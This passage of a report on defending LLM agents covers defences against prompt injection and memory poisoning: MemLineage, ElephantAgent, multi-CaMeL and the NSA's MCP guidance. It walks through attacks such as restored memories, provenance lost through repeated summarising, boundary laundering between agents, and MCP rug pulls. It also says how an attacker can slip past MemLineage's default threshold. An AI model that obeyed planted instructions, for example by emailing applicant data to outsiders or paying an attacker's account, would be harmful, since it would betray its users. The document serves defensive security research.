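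| Defence | Changed tool description | Restored old memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| Pinned tool descriptions | 0 | 10 |
| ACE, which checks where a plan sends information | 0 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard, which compares memories for consistency | 10 | 7 |
| MemLineage, which signs memories and tracks their origins | 10 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

Pinning failed the second test because the attacker restored the old hashes along with the old memory. Any reference stored beside the data has this weakness, which is why ElephantAgent keeps its ledger elsewhere. The comparison puts MemLineage at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to stop an attacker who controls the agent's storage. The test also used another programmer's version of MemLineage because the official code wasn't available.

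ElephantAgent also withstood 14 kinds of attack on the system itself, such as a fake ledger and a crash during an update, in all 140 trials. On five coding tasks, it took 2% to 7% longer than the unprotected agent, after adjusting for variation in the model's speed. A company also has to run the ledger on suitable hardware, which could be a larger burden than the delay.

ElephantAgent doesn't stop an injection that arrives in an ordinary tool result, because the system records the text as a legitimate update. But its ledger makes it possible to restore an earlier state. In ten such trials, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified from the recorded history the step at which the hostile text entered, and the system then restored the state from just before it. The user has to redo any legitimate changes made after that point.

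### Tracking where a memory came from

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the ancestry of each memory. Suppose the assistant reads a supplier's web page that gives a false address for returns. It summarises the page in its notes, and weeks later it uses the summary to tell a customer where to send a kettle. Because the assistant wrote the summary itself, a signature on it would be valid even though the address is false.

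MemLineage records who wrote each memory entry, a hash of the original source, a trust level and the entry's "parents", which are the earlier entries that influenced it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. The writer signs the entry, and the system adds it to a log in which any change can be detected. When the agent retrieves an entry, the system checks the signature, the log and the trust level. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, it also checks whether the action relies on a memory with untrusted ancestors.

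Trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for external text. A new entry *c* gets the riskiest level among its parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

The system can give every parent a weight of 1, which preserves the warning but marks many harmless notes as untrusted. Or it can use a second model to estimate the weights, which is more selective but can lose the warning. Suppose the assistant summarises its own summary several times, and the estimated weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system ignores the fifth link, so the last summary has no untrusted parent and is treated as trusted by default.

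Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of attack in a scripted simulation:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry that a certain phrase activates | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Hostile text enters through a route the agent trusts | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent summarises hostile text and later acts on the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

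The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would work in practice. Evidence from live models is limited. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In six AgentDojo banking tests with a deliberately gullible agent, the attack succeeded every time without MemLineage and never with it.

In those six tests, the agent completed two tasks when the defence only refused suspicious payments, and four when MemLineage could replace the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. The shop could similarly take the right account number from its payment records and still refund the kettle.

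Saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7. A model's response takes hundreds of times longer. These times don't include the call to a second model, which estimates the weights every time the agent saves an entry.

An attacker who knows the design can get around it. If the agent saves a note without recording its parent, or if the estimated weight falls below the threshold, the default settings let the attack through. In the simulation, a stricter mode stopped the attack in both cases, but it also blocked an action based on a reminder that the user had saved directly.

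### Unaltered is not the same as true

Suppose an assistant reads in a delivery note that a certain customer never needs an identity check, and saves this on Monday. On Friday, ElephantAgent can confirm that the saved sentence hasn't changed, but not that it was ever true. An HMAC on `requestState` has the same limit, since it protects whatever the server wrote, including mistakes.

| Defence | Unaltered since saving? | The latest version? | Free of untrusted ancestors? | True? |
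|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each memory | Yes | No | No | No |
| MemLineage | Yes | No | Yes, if the recorded parents and weights are right | No |
| ElephantAgent | Yes | Yes | No, though the history can help an auditor find out | No |

MemLineage comes closest to catching the false rule about identity checks, because it would label the rule as outside text. But a note derived from untrusted text may still be true, and a trusted source can be wrong. If an employee records the kettle's price as £300 instead of £30, the entry passes all these checks. The only remedy is to compare the price with another record, such as the original payment.

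### Which defences survive a call to a remote agent

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent calls another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider:

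1. The database agent returned the text, and CaMeL kept it away from that agent's planner.
2. The coordinator summarised the text, still without showing it to its own planner.
3. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so its planner read the hostile text and added an email to the outsider.

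The researchers call this boundary laundering. The shop's assistant could do the same by copying the delivery note into its request for a refund.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and a set of labelled values. The instruction might be "refund the given amount to the given account", with the amount and account sent separately as values. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter prevents the sender from putting tool output into the instruction. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the design is a better reason for confidence than the test results.

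This works only if every agent runs multi-CaMeL. The shop can send the amount and account as separate fields over A2A, but it can't stop the billing agent from pasting them into one prompt. The labels may also be lost on arrival.

The shop still controls what it does with the reply. If the billing agent answers with a new account number, the assistant can label the number as outside text and refuse to send money to it. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) tested a defence that treats messages from other agents as untrusted. With this defence, no attack succeeded, and the agents safely completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks. But the undefended agents completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks in the same set-up, so the test gives little evidence of how much the defence would impair a working system.

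| Defence | What the shop can still do | What the shop can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Check what it sends and receives | Check what else the billing agent's model reads |
| Pinning | Detect a changed Agent Card | Detect a change in the billing agent's model, instructions or tools |
| CaMeL | Stop a reply from adding steps to its own plan | Keep labels attached inside the billing agent |
| MemLineage | Label any notes it makes from a reply | Trace or correct the billing agent's memory |
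| ElephantAgent | Verify its own stored context | Verify the billing agent's |

A narrowed token is useful here, because the payment service can enforce a £30 limit whatever the billing agent's model has read.

### Official guidance for MCP

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published security advice for organisations that use MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns about rug pulls and describes one that also involved shadowing. A malicious server changed its instructions after its second use, and the client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through a trustworthy WhatsApp server.

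Much of the advice limits damage without relying on the model to recognise an attack. The NSA recommends placing tools and data in separate trust zones, so that tools for public data can't reach sensitive records. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only certain addresses. If the shop ran the currency converter on its own network, the proxy would stop the converter from sending data to an unknown site. The proxy wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing a customer's address to an attacker through an approved email service.

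The agency also advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review. It suggests checks such as searching for forbidden words and hidden instructions. The adaptive tests suggest an attacker can get past such searches, so the shop shouldn't rely on them to protect payments.

The NSA recommends signing sensitive messages, with expiry times and protection against replay. MCP doesn't provide these signatures, so the shop would have to add them at both ends, which is practical for its own order server but harder for another company's. The guidance predates the July revision of MCP, so its advice on sessions applies mainly to older servers. Its advice to log every tool call, including the exact arguments and the identities involved, applies to both older and newer servers. If a refund goes to the wrong account, the shop can use that log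 to find which call contained the account number and whose login the assistant used.
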